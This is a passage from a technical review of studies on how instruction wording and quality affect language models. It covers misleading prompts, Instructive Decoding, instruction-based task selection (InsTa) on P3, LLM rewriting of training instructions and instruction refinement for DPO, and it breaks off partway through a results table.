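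These single cases are more extreme than the averages. T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones. The original T0 with 11 billion parameters distinguished proper instructions from extremely misleading ones, but not from moderately misleading ones, such as a question about paraphrase. The 3-billion-parameter version did significantly better with proper instructions only when compared with having no instruction text. At least within this model family, sensitivity to meaning therefore improved with size and with more training datasets.

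In Webson and Pavlick's tests, the models used the instructions in some way, though not always as a person would. Removing the instructions lowered scores more than replacing them with irrelevant text. If the models had been ignoring the instructions, all the templates should have produced the same scores.

Most of the paper's other experiments fine-tuned a model on 4 to 256 examples with each template, so they measure how fast a model learns rather than how an already trained model responds to reworded instructions. In those tests, the answer words mattered more than the wording of the question. With 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, an older and much smaller model, by 22.2 points.

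### Why a wrong instruction can succeed where a correct one fails

The results on wrong instructions range from no loss in performance to near-total failure. In a third case, Sun and colleagues gave Flan-T5-11B several kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets, including familiar instructions for a different task with the same form of answer.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar, for the most similar training task | 60.5 |
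| Familiar, for the wrong task | 57.4 |
| New and correct, by students | 56.8 |
| New and correct, by the task's designer | 56.4 |
| Nonsense | 39.3 |
| Familiar, with "not" added to reverse it | 30.0 |

For language identification, the wrong-task instruction asked which category four words belong to. Sun and colleagues emphasise that such instructions beat the students' correct but new ones. However, the margin is only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of about two, and the students' instructions did better on three of the seven datasets, so it is fairer to call the result a tie.

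The main difference from Gu and colleagues' test is that Webson and Pavlick's wrong instructions kept the answers "yes" and "no", and Sun and colleagues' kept the form of the answer. Both studies also used rank classification. Gu and colleagues' random definitions could ask for a different kind of output, and the model had to generate the exact label, so a model that followed such a definition would score close to zero. The low score may therefore show that the model followed the wrong instruction, while the high scores in the other two studies show that the models did not.

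The combination makes sense if a model identifies the task from the layout of the input, the permitted answers, and the instruction's similarity to those used in training. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no question look like a request to judge whether one supports the other, even if the question mentions grammar. A misleading instruction can leave most of these clues in place, while a harmless paraphrase can remove one because wording that means the same to a person may be quite unlike the training prompts.

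An instruction's meaning still has some effect. Adding "not" leaves nearly all the words unchanged, yet it halved Flan-T5-11B's average score, to below its score with nonsense. This drop is expected if the model follows the reversed instruction but the evaluator still marks it against the original answers. The effect was uneven, however, and on language identification "not" lowered the score by only two points.

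### Instructive Decoding

A damaged instruction can also reveal what a model would answer regardless of the instruction, and subtracting that tendency may improve the answer. In November 2023, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, proposed a method that does this without further training. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real instruction and once with a "noisy" one. The method then chooses

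$$y_t=\arg\max\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left[z_t-\epsilon\,\tilde{z}_t\right]\right)$$

Here z_t and z̃_t are the scores (logits) under the real and noisy instructions, respectively. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The weight ε was usually 0.3.

Suppose the real instruction gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" 1.8, so the model would normally answer "yes". If the noisy instruction gives them 1.5 and 0.2, much of the preference for "yes" does not come from the real instruction. Subtracting 0.3 times the noisy scores leaves 1.55 for "yes" and 1.74 for "no", so the model answers "no" instead.

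Kim and colleagues tried several noisy instructions: a truncated and shuffled version of the original, a random word, no instruction, and an order to respond with the opposite of what the user asked. The table gives Rouge-L scores on the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions without demonstrations. OpenSNI is a LLaMA model trained on that collection.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | No instruction subtracted | "Opposite" subtracted |
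|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770M | 41.10 | 41.79 | 42.21 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI, 7B | 48.05 | 49.04 | 49.47 |
| T0, 3B | 26.58 | 29.33 | 29.46 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 23.61 | 31.21 | 31.38 |

Models trained on the collection gained between 1.1 and 1.4 points with the "opposite" instruction. T0 and Alpaca, which had not trained on the collection's definitions, gained more. The noisy instructions that did the most harm when used alone brought the largest improvements when Kim and colleagues subtracted the predictions those instructions produced.

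An empty instruction worked almost as well as the opposite instruction, so most of the benefit does not depend on reversing the meaning. With an empty instruction, the method favours tokens that the real instruction makes more probable than the input alone does. The method's score is then close to the quantity averaged in conditional mutual information, but it gives less weight to the token's log probability given the input alone.

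Scores fell sharply on some tasks despite the average gain. OpenSNI improved from 54.4 to 62.3 on answerability but fell from 43.3 to 34.6 on word analogies. When the ordinary prompt included two demonstrations, the gains shrank to about half a point for Tk-Instruct and at most 1.7 points for Alpaca. The method also needs a second set of predictions for every token, so each answer takes more computation.

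### Newer models

The largest reported effects of wording come from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies from 2024, including one that found differences of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Another found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These figures are extremes, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as researchers try more prompts. The review also concludes that ordinary instruction tuning raises average performance, but that most of the sensitivity to wording remains.

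Some tests on newer models found that the prompt made very little difference. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, frontier models scored 97 to 99 per cent with no added prompt, with an expert persona, or with a constrained answer format. On 1,037 questions, none of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between the three conditions. But scores that high leave little room for improvement, and the questions already make clear what to do. The researchers could not rule out that prompts affected smaller models, whose scores varied more.

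Wording can also matter little when the instruction applies to only one part of a larger system. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes an agent that forecasts time series. When the researchers reworded its rules for using tools, accuracy rose by 0.17 and 1.71 points in two subject areas and fell by 1.95 points in a third.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested linguistic changes to the prompts for 120 tasks on five models. Some tasks were much more sensitive than others, and the same change could help one model and hurt another, so advice about phrasing may not carry over between models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models are still sensitive to prompts, but that some of this sensitivity has shifted to things like the requested output format, the order of turns in a conversation and the tools available.

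Any test of wording also has to allow for variation between identical runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in all three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them every time. A researcher who had reworded the problems between GPT-6-Sol's runs might have mistaken some of this variation for an effect of wording.

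*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the versions in a family.

This fall does not measure sensitivity to instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the versions can differ in objects and layout as well as wording, so the questions change too. Requiring several correct answers also lowers the score. Four independent answers, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, would all be right only 88.5 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one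 model in a calibration group had got wrong, which makes failures more common than on simple questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and clearer instructions may not help much when a model has misread the picture.

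## Cleaning the instructions of P3: a before-and-after comparison

In *Instruction Matters, a Simple yet Effective Task Selection Approach in Instruction Tuning*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on P3 before and after its templates were cleaned. Average accuracy on 11 held-out datasets rose by about five points after the clean-up, but most of the gain came from one dataset. They also used the templates to choose each model's training tasks, so the clean-up changed the training tasks as well as the instructions.

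### Choosing tasks by their instructions

A developer who cares about one target task may do better by training on a few related tasks than on a whole collection. In *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that training on a small number of key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on the full set, and that removing those tasks hurt performance substantially. They identified related tasks by pairwise transfer, training a separate model on each task and testing it on the others. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 32 hours on one GPU for each of P3's 35 training tasks, or 1,120 hours in all.

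Their own method, InsTa (Instruction-based Task Selector), compares only the instructions. An existing model called Sentence Transformer turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two instructions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

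$$\mathrm{Score}(I_i,I_j)=\cos\big(E(I_i),E(I_j)\big)$$

InsTa scores every template of the target task against every template of every training task and picks the five training tasks with the highest scores. Lee and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on 50,000 examples from each. They evaluated the model by rank classification and averaged the results over all the target task's templates.

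A target task has about ten templates and a training task about eight, so each pair of tasks produces roughly 85 scores. Only the highest score matters, so a single unusual template can cause a whole dataset to be selected. The invented scores below show how this could happen when the target task is choosing the right ending for a story.

| Training dataset | Template | Similarity to the target |
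|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Summarise this article | 0.25 |
| News summaries | Write the full text that goes with this summary | 0.70 |
| Reading questions | Choose the answer that fits the passage | 0.60 |

InsTa would rank the news summaries first because of their second template, even if the reading questions were much better training data. Without that template, the news summaries would score only 0.25.

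### Aligning the selector

Ordinary embeddings reflect a sentence's overall meaning, which does not always match the task it describes. Two instructions about films may get similar embeddings even when one is to rate a film and the other is to summarize its plot. *Instruction Embedding* (2024) addresses this weakness by training embeddings to represent the task. In its test, these worked better than ordinary embeddings for choosing a varied set of training instructions.

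Lee and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the embedding model on the templates of the collection. They call this step alignment. It uses pairs of instructions, with y = 1 if both belong to the same task and y = 0 if they come from different types of task. The loss is

$$L(I_i,I_j,y)=\big(y-\mathrm{Score}(I_i,I_j)\big)^2$$

A similarity of 0.7 between two templates gives a loss of 0.09 if they are for the same task and 0.49 if they are for different types of task, in which case training lowers their similarity. Lee and colleagues left out pairs of templates for different tasks of the same type, because such tasks are neither the same nor clearly unrelated. Alignment took about five minutes on one GPU.

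With its single definition per task, Super-NaturalInstructions provides no matching pairs, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each definition.

### What the refinement changed

Lee and colleagues call the clean-up instruction refinement, and for P3 it had two parts.

They first excluded templates that turn a dataset into a different task. Their example is a summarisation dataset template in which the model must generate a document from its summary. P3's creators had allowed such templates to increase variety.

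Lee and colleagues also standardised the placeholders, the names that mark the blanks in a template. They renamed blanks "text" if they held part of the input and "candidate" if they held the permitted answers. One original template for WiC, a dataset about word senses, begins "Does the word {{word}} have the same meaning in these two sentences?" and then has blanks called "sentence1" and "sentence2". A selector could match this template to another because they share these names, or learn during alignment to recognise a dataset by its placeholders.

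Neither change corrects a false instruction. "Write a document from this summary" is accurate because the paired response is a document. It just describes the dataset's main task poorly, which matters when a selector chooses whole datasets. Standardising the placeholders makes the format more consistent, but P3 replaces them with data before training, so their names never appear in the training text.

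### Scores before and after

The plain selector uses the embedding model without fine-tuning, and the aligned selector uses the fine-tuned version. RTE, CB and the three rounds of ANLI test entailment. In COPA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze, the model chooses the best continuation of a text. In Winogrande and WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. WiC tests word senses.

| Dataset | Plain, before | Plain, after | Change | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Change |
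|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 73.39 | 73.86 | +0.47 | 74.69 | 77.87 | +3.18 |
| CB | 50.26 | 55.10 | +4.84 | 54.08 | 56.89 | +2.81 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 34.00 | 36.82 | +2.82 | 35.08 | 38.28 | +3.20 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.91 | 34.77 | +0.86 | 34.72 | 36.30 | +1.58 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.97 | 35.27 | +1.30 | 35.19 | 37.18 | +1.99 |
| COPA | 82.63 | 91.00 | +8.37 | 87.50 | 92.50 | +5.00 |
| HellaSwag | 36.31 | 27.63 | −8.68 | 36.46 | 31.40 | −5.06 |
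| StoryCloze | 43.27 | 94.10 | +50.83 | 48.42 | 95.86 | +47.44 |
| Winogrande | 55.54 | 55.26 | −0.28 | 55.01 | 56.37 | +1.36 |
| WSC | 64.06 | 56.13 | −7.93 | 64.06 | 64.42 | +0.36 |
| WiC | 50.69 | 52.84 | +2.15 | 51.22 | 50.61 | −0.61 |
| Average | 50.73 | 55.70 | +4.97 | 52.40 | 57.97 | +5.57 |

StoryCloze accounts for 93 per cent of the plain selector's total gain and 77 per cent of the aligned selector's. For the plain selector, the 11 changes add up to 54.75 points. Taking out StoryCloze leaves 3.92 points over ten datasets:

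$$\frac{54.75}{11}=4.98\qquad\qquad\frac{54.75-50.83}{10}=0.39$$

The same calculation for the aligned selector gives

$$\frac{61.25}{11}=5.57\qquad\qquad\frac{61.25-47.44}{10}=1.38$$

Leaving out only the largest gain is a harsh test because HellaSwag's large fall stays in. Leaving out both datasets gives average gains of 1.4 and 2.1 points, close to the median changes of 1.3 and 2.0 over all 11 datasets. For most datasets, refinement seems to have raised scores by one or two points. The aligned selector's gain is the more convincing of the two because nine of its 11 scores rose, although five of those nine were on entailment. The comparison has no error ranges, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

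Alignment may have benefited more because the excluded templates would also have distorted its training. A request to summarise and a request to write a document from a summary would have counted as the same task, and the loss would have pulled their embeddings together.

### What happened on StoryCloze and HellaSwag

StoryCloze offers two endings for each story, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. Before refinement, both selectors gave scores slightly below that. With the plain selector, the score was 43.27, lower than the 46.30 that T5 scored without any instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to the selection of irrelevant tasks.

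Other results support their explanation. Training on five randomly chosen tasks gave 51.48 on StoryCloze, training on all 35 gave 84.82, and pairwise transfer gave 97.37. StoryCloze performance therefore seems to depend on a few datasets, much like Zhou and colleagues' key tasks. Models do very well after training on these datasets but learn almost nothing useful for StoryCloze without them. A 50-point gain is a large practical benefit for anyone targeting StoryCloze, but it is a poor guide to how refinement affects other tasks.

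On HellaSwag, the unrefined templates led to a better choice of training tasks. The plain selector scored 36.31 with them, above the 33.58 scored by the 11-billion-parameter T0. With the refined templates it scored 27.63, about the same as with five random tasks (27.92) and not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four endings. Evidently, a template that misrepresents a dataset can lead the selector to useful training data by accident.

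HellaSwag scores are also unusually sensitive to the test prompt. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues found that removing the instruction at test time raised T0's median score on HellaSwag from 33.65 to 57.93 per cent. A difference of five or nine points between two sets of training tasks may therefore reflect how well the model handles the test templates more than its ability to choose an ending.

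The next table compares the refined and unrefined selectors with other ways of choosing training tasks. The last column leaves out StoryCloze.

| Training tasks | Average of 11 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 43.94 | 43.19 |
| All 35 (the 3-billion-parameter T0) | 50.87 | 47.48 |
| Five by similarity of instructions with their inputs | 50.62 | 46.25 |
| Five by plain InsTa, unrefined | 50.73 | 51.48 |
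| Five by plain InsTa, refined | 55.70 | 51.87 |
| Five by aligned InsTa, unrefined | 52.40 | 52.80 |
| Five by aligned InsTa, refined | 57.97 | 54.18 |
| Five by pairwise transfer | 57.86 | 53.91 |

Without refinement, InsTa looks no better than training on all tasks over the 11 datasets, but it is four points better if we exclude the one dataset where it failed severely. Choosing tasks by their instructions thus worked fairly well with the original templates, and refinement mainly prevented that one failure.

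Averages over so few datasets can mislead in other comparisons too. Lee and colleagues report that alignment works better with more templates per task, since the average rises from 56.78 with four templates to 57.97 with the full set of about 6.5. Nearly all of that rise comes from one dataset, WSC, which went from 53.00 to 64.42.

### Whether the training text changed

Refinement changed which tasks InsTa selected. It may also have changed the text T5 trained on, but it is unclear whether Lee and colleagues removed the excluded templates from the fine-tuning data.

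In their method section, they say that they excluded the templates from "selector training", which suggests that the refinement affected only the selector. But the plain selector has no training stage, and its results changed too, so the refinement must have affected more than selector training, including at least the templates that the selector compared.

The template counts suggest that T5 may still have trained on the excluded templates. Lee and colleagues list an average of 8.45 templates per task for P3 but used an average of 6.54 to align the selector. Sanh and colleagues report similar figures for T0's training datasets, 8.03 templates in all and 5.7 that keep the original task. So 8.45 appears to be the average for the full set, and 6.54 the average after exclusions.

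An appendix suggests the opposite. In describing the experiment on the number of templates, Lee and colleagues say they used the same instructions for task selection, model training and inference. Read literally, this means that T5 was not trained on templates excluded from selection. But it could mean only that they kept these stages unchanged while varying the number of templates used for alignment.

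If the excluded templates did leave the training data, their removal probably didn't cause the higher scores. Sanh and colleagues tested the effect of such templates with T0, keeping the datasets and the number of training steps the same. Adding templates that change a dataset's task raised the median score on 9 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between test templates on eight of them. So the kind of template that misled InsTa was useful for training, at least for a model trained on 39 datasets. The effect could differ for a model trained on five datasets chosen for one target.

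### Separating selection from training text

A control experiment would vary the two uses of the templates independently:

| | T5 trains on all templates | T5 trains on refined templates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks selected with all templates | A | B |
| Tasks selected with refined templates | C | D |

The difference between A and C would measure the effect of better selection, since each dataset's training text stays the same. The difference between C and D would measure the effect of cleaner training text, since the five datasets stay the same. Lee and colleagues' "before" score belongs in A, but their "after" score could belong in C or D.

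Every cell would need the same number of examples, the same test templates, and several training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. Another run that excluded templates without renaming placeholders would separate the effects of the two parts of the refinement. If the StoryCloze explanation is right, C should already score around 94 on that dataset.

Even a clear gain from C to D would show only that a model aimed at one task learns more from templates for a dataset's main task than from a wider mixture. It would not show that accurate instructions are better than inaccurate ones, because the excluded templates were accurate. Lee and colleagues conclude only that instruction quality matters for task selection, and their results support this, mostly through StoryCloze. The results provide almost no evidence about what a model learns from a well-written instruction when the tasks and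 responses stay the same.

They tested only T5 with 3 billion parameters and suggest that irrelevant tasks might harm a much larger model less. But the selector seems to work without human-written instructions. GPT-4 wrote the definitions for 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. A model trained on the 70 most similar tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions averaged 36.61, compared with 30.52 for one trained on all 756.

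### Whether similarity finds useful data

Later work casts doubt on how reliably similar embeddings identify useful training data. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using a small set of examples from a target task to choose individual training examples for it. They ranked a large pool by similarity to the target, divided it into ten groups from nearest to farthest, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group.

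With embeddings from an ordinary sentence encoder, similarity was only weakly related to the model's loss on the target examples. For the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, the group farthest from the target examples gave the lowest loss. Only LESS was a consistent measure. It uses gradients to estimate how training on each example would change the model's weights, and favours examples that would change them in the same direction as the target examples do. LESS needs much more computation because the model has to process the whole pool and calculate gradients for it.

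The nearest group chosen by sentence embeddings had a higher loss than the nearest group chosen by LESS, but it led to better answers on four of five target tasks. When Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples, LESS did best on three of the five tasks. As the number of examples grew, random selection often matched or beat many of the popular methods. With a newer pool of training data, sentence embeddings did at least as well as LESS.

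These findings are compatible with InsTa's success, partly because "random" means something different in each study. Nayak and colleagues drew random examples from the whole pool, so even a small sample would usually include many kinds of task. Lee and colleagues drew five whole tasks at random from 35, which could easily miss every useful one. In P3, the closest equivalent to Nayak and colleagues' baseline is training on all 35 tasks. Refined plain InsTa beat that by 4.8 points, and beat training on five random tasks by 11.8 points.

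The studies also embedded different text. InsTa compares instructions alone, while Nayak and colleagues compared whole examples, in which the subject matter of the input can outweigh the task. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added inputs to the instructions, which lowered their selector's average from 55.70 to 50.62. Instructions may be more useful than whole examples for choosing among tasks, but no one has yet run Nayak and colleagues' tests on InsTa.

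### Similar examples and early gains

Selection can matter so much partly because a small amount of training data can have a large effect. In *Zero-Shot Generalization during Instruction Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) saved many versions of Llama-2-7B during training and tested each on held-out tasks. On Super-NaturalInstructions, Rouge scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within ten training steps, or about 160 examples. Some of this early gain may come from learning the expected form of the answers, since Kung and Peng's T5 learned to give permitted labels from one example per task.

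In another test, on a collection called Flan-mini, the model trained on one task after another instead of a mixture. The loss on three held-out tasks fell suddenly, each at a different step (150, 400 and 450). This resembles the StoryCloze result, where performance seemed to depend on whether training included a few particular datasets.

He, Ding and colleagues then changed only the order of the training examples. They embedded each one, measured its distance from the test set, and trained one model on the nearest examples first and another on the farthest first. Loss on held-out tasks fell quickly when the nearest examples came first, while starting with the farthest was worse than a random order. They conclude that much of what looks like generalisation to a new task depends on similarity between individual training and test examples. They object to selecting data by task because people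 define the boundaries between tasks and a model may not follow them.

This objection applies to InsTa, which takes 50,000 examples from a chosen dataset however much they differ. But InsTa needs only a written instruction for the target task, while the nearest-first method needs the test examples. The nearest-first method also measures distance between whole examples, so its benefit could come from a shared topic or answer format as easily as from a similar instruction.

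## Rewriting instructions with a language model before training

Large instruction collections are too big to check by hand, so researchers increasingly use a language model to rewrite the instructions. Unlike simple edits such as renaming the blanks in P3's templates, a model can supply missing context or repair an ambiguous request, but it can also change the task without anyone noticing. Most rewriting studies replaced the responses as well as the instructions, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

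### Converting collections to one format

In an early study, *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) rewrote instructions but kept the original responses. They suspected that mixing collections with different instruction styles harms training, so they used GPT-3.5 to convert instructions from other collections into the style of Super-NaturalInstructions, which has a task definition followed by solved examples. Their prompt contained a few hand-picked pairs that expressed the same task in both styles, then a new instruction to convert.

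For comparison, they also converted instructions with fixed rules that copied whatever fit the new format and left the rest blank. For FLAN, the rules left the definition blank and added solved examples from the training data.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions combined with CrossFit, FLAN or P3, and tested it on the held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. In another, they trained only on Super-NaturalInstructions and converted test prompts from four other collections. The table gives average exact match.

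| What they converted | Original format | Fixed rules | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 38.2 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Test prompts | 4.6 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

Converting the training data raised scores by half a point, and converting it with rules worked as well as using GPT-3.5. Converting the test prompts raised scores by over 30 points, but most of that gain probably came from the solved examples and the familiar layout, because rule-based conversion produced nearly all of it without adding any definitions.

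Conversion helped more when the training set was small. When Liang and colleagues combined 20 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 20 different ones from P3, converting the P3 tasks raised exact match from 28.3 to 30.7. When the same 20 tasks came from both collections, conversion raised it from 29.3 to 30.8.

GPT-3.5 sometimes altered a task or invented restrictions. This happened even in one of the hand-picked pairs, where the original task was to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, but the converted task was to decide whether a review was good or bad, counting neutral reviews as good. To reduce such errors, Liang and colleagues generated up to 32 conversions of each instruction and favoured those under which another model, GPT-J, gave the highest probability to the correct answer to a solved example. Generating more conversions kept improving results for test prompts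 but brought little further gain for training data, and they concluded that the model was less sensitive to this kind of noise in training.

### CoachLM

*CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to imitate expert editors. Seventeen language experts spent 129 person-days on 6,000 instruction–response pairs from the Alpaca dataset, setting aside 1,088 as unsuitable and revising 2,301 of the rest. They changed the instruction in 1,079 pairs, and about two-thirds of those changes only tidied the language or layout.

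Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGLM2, a 6-billion-parameter model, to turn an original pair into its revised version. They used only the most heavily edited 30 per cent of the revisions, because including lightly edited pairs made the model worse at revising. They used this model, CoachLM, to revise all 52,000 pairs in the Alpaca dataset, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result.

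A judge model called PandaLM compared each answer with a reference answer. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Test set | Original Alpaca data | With the experts' revisions | Revised by CoachLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoachLM150 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| PandaLM170 | 62.6% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna80 | 38.8% | 42.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-Instruct252 | 53.8% | 55.0% | 76.0% |

These gains come mostly from the responses, whose average length rose from 43.9 to 143.1 words. CoachLM changed only about 8,000 of the 52,000 instructions, and the average edit across all instructions was 3.4 words. Liu and colleagues also report that the share of high-quality pairs rose from 17.7 to 78.9 per cent, but ChatGPT rated only the accuracy of the responses. PandaLM may have favoured longer answers. Three human reviewers saw a smaller improvement, from 58.6 to 64.3 points out of 100.

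Liu and colleagues looked for a separate effect of the instructions in a sample of 150 revised pairs. Reviewers' scores for the responses rose by 3.8 points overall and by 8.8 points in the 18 pairs whose instructions had changed. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a clear instruction helps produce a good response. The evidence is weak because 18 pairs is a small sample and those pairs had worse responses to begin with.

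### Building new examples from low-scoring ones

More recent work discards the original pairing altogether. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues merged weak examples into new ones. (Zile Yang, the lead author, is not the Yang of *What Prompts Don't Say*.) Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rates 300,932 examples from five public collections, and an algorithm corrects ratings that look wrong next to those of similar examples. Those scoring 0 to 2 out of 5 go forward.
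2. A clustering algorithm groups similar examples and picks representatives of each group.
3. GPT-4o-mini removes examples that depend on their exact layout, such as code and tables.
4. For a pair of representatives, it lists the key terms, judges how closely the topics are related, and merges the two into a new instruction and response. It does this in three ways, chosen from nine fixed strategies.
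5. It checks each result for missing terms, an unclear question, missing context or an inadequate answer. Fixed rules then select a repair prompt, and GPT-4o-mini tries again up to twice.
6. A second round of checks and repairs changes only the response.

This produced 54,888 new examples from 123,786 low-scoring ones. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks covering exam questions, truthfulness, school mathematics, reasoning, and questions in several languages.

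| Training data | Examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| All low-scoring examples | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random low-scoring examples | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| One-to-one rewriting | 54,888 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Merging in one step, without checks | 54,888 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| Rule-guided reconstruction | 54,888 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| The whole collection | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 |

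Reconstruction beat the untouched low-scoring data by 6.5 points with Mistral and 5.6 with Llama. Part of that gain came from using fewer examples, because a random sample of the same size also beat the full low-scoring set. Reconstruction beat the random sample by 3.9 and 2.7 points. The multilingual benchmark, TyDiQA, also accounted for a large share of the gain over the full low-scoring set. Without it, that gain would be 4.7 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Llama.

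One-to-one rewriting is closest to what people usually mean by cleaning instructions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each example separately to improve it, and models trained on the rewritten examples scored about two points lower than models trained on the same number of untouched ones. Each of those figures comes from a single training run. Two Mistral runs on the whole collection produced MMLU scores with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so the deficit may be chance. Even so, these results show no sign that rewriting examples one at a time helps.

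Yang and colleagues also checked 30 of the new examples by hand. The question was clear in 28, but the answer was faithful to the sources in only 18, and just 14 met all five criteria. In a separate example, reconstruction turned five requests for short app reviews into a discussion of apps as companions on a digital journey. The model trained on such data still improved, so faithful rewriting was not essential to the gain. Yang and colleagues warn that reconstruction may also change the mix of tasks and subjects, and that they cannot attribute the improvement to quality alone.

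### Weak instructions in preference learning

The most direct case for refining instructions comes from preference learning. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, argue that a poor instruction limits how good the responses to it can be, and so limits what a model can learn by comparing them. (Seohyeong Lee, the lead author, is not the Lee of the InsTa study.)

Their main training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an instruction x, the training data contain a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. DPO makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model:

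$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{r(y^+)}{r(y^-)},\qquad r(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here p_θ is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under the fixed copy, and r(y) is the ratio of the two for a response y. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The size of each update is proportional to the weight σ(−u), which starts at 0.5 for every pair because u starts at 0. Once the model separates a pair clearly, at u = 3 for example, the weight falls to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training.

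Lee and colleagues reason that a vague instruction harms both responses in a preference pair. The better response is mediocre, so the model learns from a poor example, and the worse one may be so bad that the model quickly learns to tell the two apart. They sorted 1,500 instructions from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, by quality and had Llama-3-8B write 16 responses to each. A reward model, used as a stand-in for human judgement, then scored the responses.

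| Instructions | Average reward of the best response | Average reward of the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.150 | 0.092 |
| Low quality | 0.128 | 0.063 |

The gap between best and worst is slightly smaller for good instructions, which is consistent with the argument. But poor instructions may also involve harder or stranger requests, so sorting existing instructions by quality cannot show that their wording caused the difference.

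### One instruction through the loop

In Lee and colleagues' method, the model to be trained writes two responses to an instruction, and a reward model scores them. If the lower reward is below a threshold of 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format, and comments briefly on each. GPT-4o is then told to rewrite the instruction based on these comments while preserving its intent. The model writes two new responses, and the reward model scores them. The loop runs until both responses reach the threshold or it has run three times. The response with the higher reward becomes y⁺ and the other y⁻.

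The table's instructions, ratings and responses come from one of the paper's examples, though some are paraphrased. The rewards are invented because the paper does not give them.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear? |
| First two responses | 2 cm; 2.5 cm |
| Rewards | 0.05 and 0.07, so the instruction needs refinement |
| Ratings | 1 for clarity, specificity, completeness and answerability; 3 for safety and conciseness; 4 for format |
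| Revised instruction | Give the typical length of needles that vets use in monkeys' ears, with the context and purpose |
| New responses | 1 to 1.5 inches, for biopsies or washing the ear canal; 1 inch, for taking blood, injections or removing fluid |
| Rewards | 0.14 and 0.16, so the loop stops |

The first two responses were guesses, so preferring one to the other would teach the model little except to guess confidently. The new responses contain information that a judge can compare. But the best response to the original question was probably to ask which needle the user meant, and the revised pair doesn't train the model to do that.

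It is unclear how many instructions the loop changed. Lee and colleagues say they refined about 30 per cent, using a threshold of 0.13, but they report an average lower reward of only 0.100 before refinement, which suggests a larger share. The average after refinement was 0.114, so some instructions were still below the threshold.

### Results with Llama and Mistral

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions, with and without refinement. For AlpacaEval, the table gives two win rates against a 2023 version of GPT-4, one corrected for answer length ("length-controlled") and one uncorrected ("ordinary"). For MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and Evol-Instruct, a set of more complex requests, the win rates are against GPT-3.5, and a language model also scored each answer individually.

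| Measure, after DPO | Llama, original | Llama, refined | Mistral, original | Mistral, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
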